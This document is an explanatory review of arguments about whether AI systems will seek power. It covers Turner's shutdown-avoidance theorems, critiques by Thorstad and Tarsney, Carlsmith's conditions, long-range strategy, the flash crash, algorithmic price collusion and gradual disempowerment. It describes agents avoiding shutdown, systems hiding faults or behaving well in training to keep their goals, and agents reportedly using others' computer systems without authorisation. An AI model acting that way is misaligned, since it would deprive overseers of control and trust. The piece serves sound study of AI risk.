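Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards.

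Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different state where it stays forever. If being off and the three other final states are equally likely to be best for the agent's goal, entering the room is optimal in three cases out of four.

The theorem holds even without that assumption about likelihood. Four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways. The 10 goes to the off state in 6 of them and to a state behind one of the doors in the other 18, so most assignments make it better to stay on. The same is true for any four different rewards. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

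One measure of an agent's power in a state is the average reward it could get from there across many possible goals. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state is worth ½ on average. A choice between two states is worth ⅔, a choice among three is worth ¾, and a choice among *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), so the hundredth option adds only about 0.0001. With rewards like these, an agent has a strong reason to avoid dead ends but very little reason to keep collecting options.

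Seeking more power can also waste time. Suppose a long route leads to three final states and a short route leads to only two of them. The long route gives more power, ¾ against ⅔, but the short route reaches the best of the three states in two cases out of three. In those cases, an agent that dislikes delay even slightly should take the short route.

The theorem applies to agents that always see the current state, face a finite number of states, and follow an optimal policy. The result about shutdown also requires them to maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. The theorem doesn't cover taking resources from others, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would do. They also state that they haven't proved that superintelligent systems will seek power.

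Critics objected that trained systems are nowhere near optimal. A perfect policy for a complicated environment would be like a complete list of right answers, which tells us little about a system with limited knowledge and computing power. Turner at first defended the approach, but later wrote that the critics had been right and that ignoring them had made his work much less useful. He also thinks the paper wrongly treats the reward used in training as the trained system's goal. Reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and the system may pursue something else.

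Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* partly answers the objection by extending the result to agents that aren't optimal. In the example with the doors, suppose the agent notices only two of the four final states, chosen at random, and goes to the better one. Averaged over all 24 ways of assigning the rewards, it still ends up behind one of the doors three times out of four. The result therefore doesn't require perfect choices, but it does require treating all the assignments alike, and real designers don't choose goals at random.

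### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this counting. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has six states and the room still has three doors, six of the nine possible best states are harmless. The same reasoning then implies that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there.

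If the number of states predicts what agents do, designers can make agents safe by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see the six ways of counting sheep as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, and we can learn little about shutdown from the original three cases out of four.

Thorstad also points out that he could commit many crimes against an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more ways to rearrange his values so that he would prefer a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent's training may make some goals far more likely than others.

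This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's simpler point. A system that wants to deliver more parcels would benefit from more vans, however one counts the states. Whether it would take other people's vans depends on what else it cares about. Thorstad would benefit from more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity must therefore show that AI systems will want resources strongly enough to override everything else they value.

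Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may be of little use for prediction. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't tell which option would give it more power. For example, ten vans are worth more than a laboratory to a courier but less to a drug company. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power. This makes sense because such power would include control of both the vans and the laboratory.

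As evidence that language models are guided by more than the goal they are given, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about an imaginary case may not match its behaviour during a long task. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had used other organisations' computer systems without authorisation.

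### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives three conditions for identifying systems that could seek power over people in a way worth worrying about. His argument does not rely on optimal agents.

*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Carlsmith says this doesn't require AGI. A system that was extremely good at hacking but poor at everything else could meet the condition, and so could a group of smaller systems working together.

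*Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to reach an objective, using a model of the world. This doesn't require generality either. Carlsmith counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an agentic planner and thinks various self-driving cars qualify too. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't count unless it chooses what to write in order to advance an objective of its own.

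*Strategic awareness* is the condition that requires breadth. The system must have a model of the world good enough to answer questions such as "What would happen if I had more computing power?" or "What would happen if I tried to stop people from turning me off?" about as well as people can, and it must use that model when it plans. AlphaGo fails this condition because its model covers only the Go board.

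A system can have broad knowledge but a narrow range of skills. As one precaution, Carlsmith considers making strategically aware systems as specialised as possible. For example, a trading system might have a detailed model of banks, regulators and its owners, but only be able to place orders. It might not count as generally intelligent, because general intelligence is usually defined by the range of tasks a system can do. In practice, though, a world model that good would probably be easy to use for other tasks.

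Carlsmith thinks developers may not build systems that meet all three conditions. Translating texts and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, and firms often benefit from specialised tools. But he expects strong incentives to build such systems, because many valuable tasks benefit from those abilities. Training may also produce the abilities when developers don't intend it to. In 2021 he put the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to over 10%.

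### Whether machines would win at long-range strategy

A machine might have to outmanoeuvre people for years to keep resources they want back. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that AI would have much of an advantage at this. They accept that AI may eventually far outperform today's people in many fields, but argue that its opponents would have their own AI tools for shorter tasks, such as writing software, designing bridges and securing computers.

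Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. The fully automated firm has a decisive advantage only if AI is also much better than humans at setting long-term strategy. They think it won't be, because the world is too unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model forecasts tomorrow's rain far better than a simple rule does, but for a day next year it is hardly better than the seasonal average.

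Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army tests of cognitive ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

Another of their arguments is about training. Suppose a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. Only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), so the system rarely gets a reward to learn from.

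Among several objections, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website for work on AI safety, argued that the weather is a misleading comparison because it keeps returning to the same seasonal averages, whereas wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time. For example, a firm that grows by 12% a year will be about 72% larger after 30 years than one that started at the same size and grew by 10%. The faster-growing firm only has to make slightly better decisions each year and reinvest the gains, which doesn't require predicting anything 30 years ahead.

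This is the most important objection for the control of resources, because having resources makes it easier to get more. The Swedish figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because test scores may not measure what makes a good leader, and the average score among chief executives rises with the size of the firm.

The commenter who criticised the weather comparison also asked how people would tell their short-range tools what to do. In a conflict over computer networks, somebody must define what counts as a break-in before a tool can prevent one. If the attacker keeps finding methods that the definition doesn't cover, the defenders' task is open-ended. Barak and Edelman partly answer this by suggesting that AI tools could help write software that is provably free of certain faults.

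The longest exchange was about whether developers could keep powerful systems focused on short-range goals. Another commenter described how attempts to correct a system might backfire. Suppose a programming system learns to hide its faults, and its owners train it on every case they eventually discover. The training might teach it to be honest, or it might favour systems that plan far enough ahead never to be found out. The commenter guessed a 40% chance of serious trouble of this kind, and about 25% for a different problem, in which a system with long-term goals behaves well during training so that nobody changes those goals.

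One of the essay's authors replied that deception would have to be extremely consistent to show that powerful systems can't be limited to short-range goals. The commenter agreed that inconsistent deception would be much better, but pointed out that people might still be unable to tell the deceptive systems from the honest ones.

When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had had little success outside games. Developers now routinely use it to train language models for long tasks, so the difficulty of learning from distant rewards is less of a barrier than it seemed. Their point that people will have AI tools too still holds. If they are right about strategy, general intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine control of resources, because even a very general system might have no great advantage over people with good tools.

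### Harm from software with no wider aims

A program can do damage without a strategy if people have already given it control of something valuable. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, their joint explanation of the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported that an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

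High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if nobody new wants to buy. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, and some shares briefly sold for a cent.

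The causes are still disputed, and US prosecutors later blamed part of the crash on a trader in London who placed large orders he intended to cancel. But none of the programs needed general intelligence to take part. As in Mallery's example from the 1980s, they lacked the common sense to detect that something had gone wrong.

An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. This fits Carlsmith's view that systems which don't seek power are easier to contain, because the power they already have limits the harm they can do. The selling program didn't try to get round the pause, as a strategically aware system that aimed to keep selling might have.

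Harm from pricing software can be harder to notice. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. With two firms and 15 possible prices, the firms might have charged any of 225 combinations of prices in the previous round. For each combination, a program estimates the long-run profit from each of its 15 possible next prices, so its estimates fill a table of 3,375 numbers.

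The programs started with no knowledge of the market and experimented over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate except through their prices. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

(profit earned − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The programs typically captured between 70% and 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over ordinary competition. If competition would have earned the firms 100 and a monopoly 200, the firms earned 170 to 190. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how human cartels stop their members from undercutting each other.

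A simulated market is much simpler than a real one, and few firms could afford so many rounds of experiments. But Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found signs of a similar effect at German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation fit Bostrom's description only in that they earned money. They didn't understand what money was or know that they had a competitor. They still transferred wealth from customers to firms, and a regulator looking for messages between the firms would have found none. A safeguard like the trading pause wouldn't help either, because no sudden event would trigger it.

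### Losing control by delegation

People could also lose control of resources by handing over one decision at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen across a whole society without any AI system seeking power. Firms and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, that reason for serving people weakens.

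At the depot, the owner might first let software plan the routes, then choose the suppliers, then negotiate the contracts. Each step saves money, and competitors who refuse to do the same may go out of business. After ten years, nobody at the firm remembers how to run the depot by hand. The owner can still legally switch the software off, but doing so would stop deliveries and probably ruin the firm.

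Similarly, a government could more easily ignore a strike or a tax revolt if most of its revenue came from taxing automated firms and software did most of its work. Some political scientists think large oil revenues have had this effect on governments. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people's loss of influence in one area to spread to others. For example, rich automated firms could pay for lobbying and media campaigns, which would make it harder for citizens to protect their interests by changing the law.

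Kulveit and colleagues are right that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. People could own the automated firms and live on the profits, as shareholders do today, and could vote to share those profits widely. But property rights and elections depend on courts, police and governments continuing to respect them, and those institutions might not have enough reason to do so once they no longer needed most people's work. They might still do so, since laws and habits can last long after the conditions that produced them.

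People could lose their influence over resources if specialised AI systems can together do most of the work that gives people this influence, including open-ended tasks such as deciding what to do when the police close the main road. Nobody would have to build a general system or plan the economy from the centre, so a capability threshold that applies to one system at a time could miss the change. But if only general systems can do the open-ended tasks well, a society that used only specialised ones would still need people for those tasks, and those people would keep some bargaining power.
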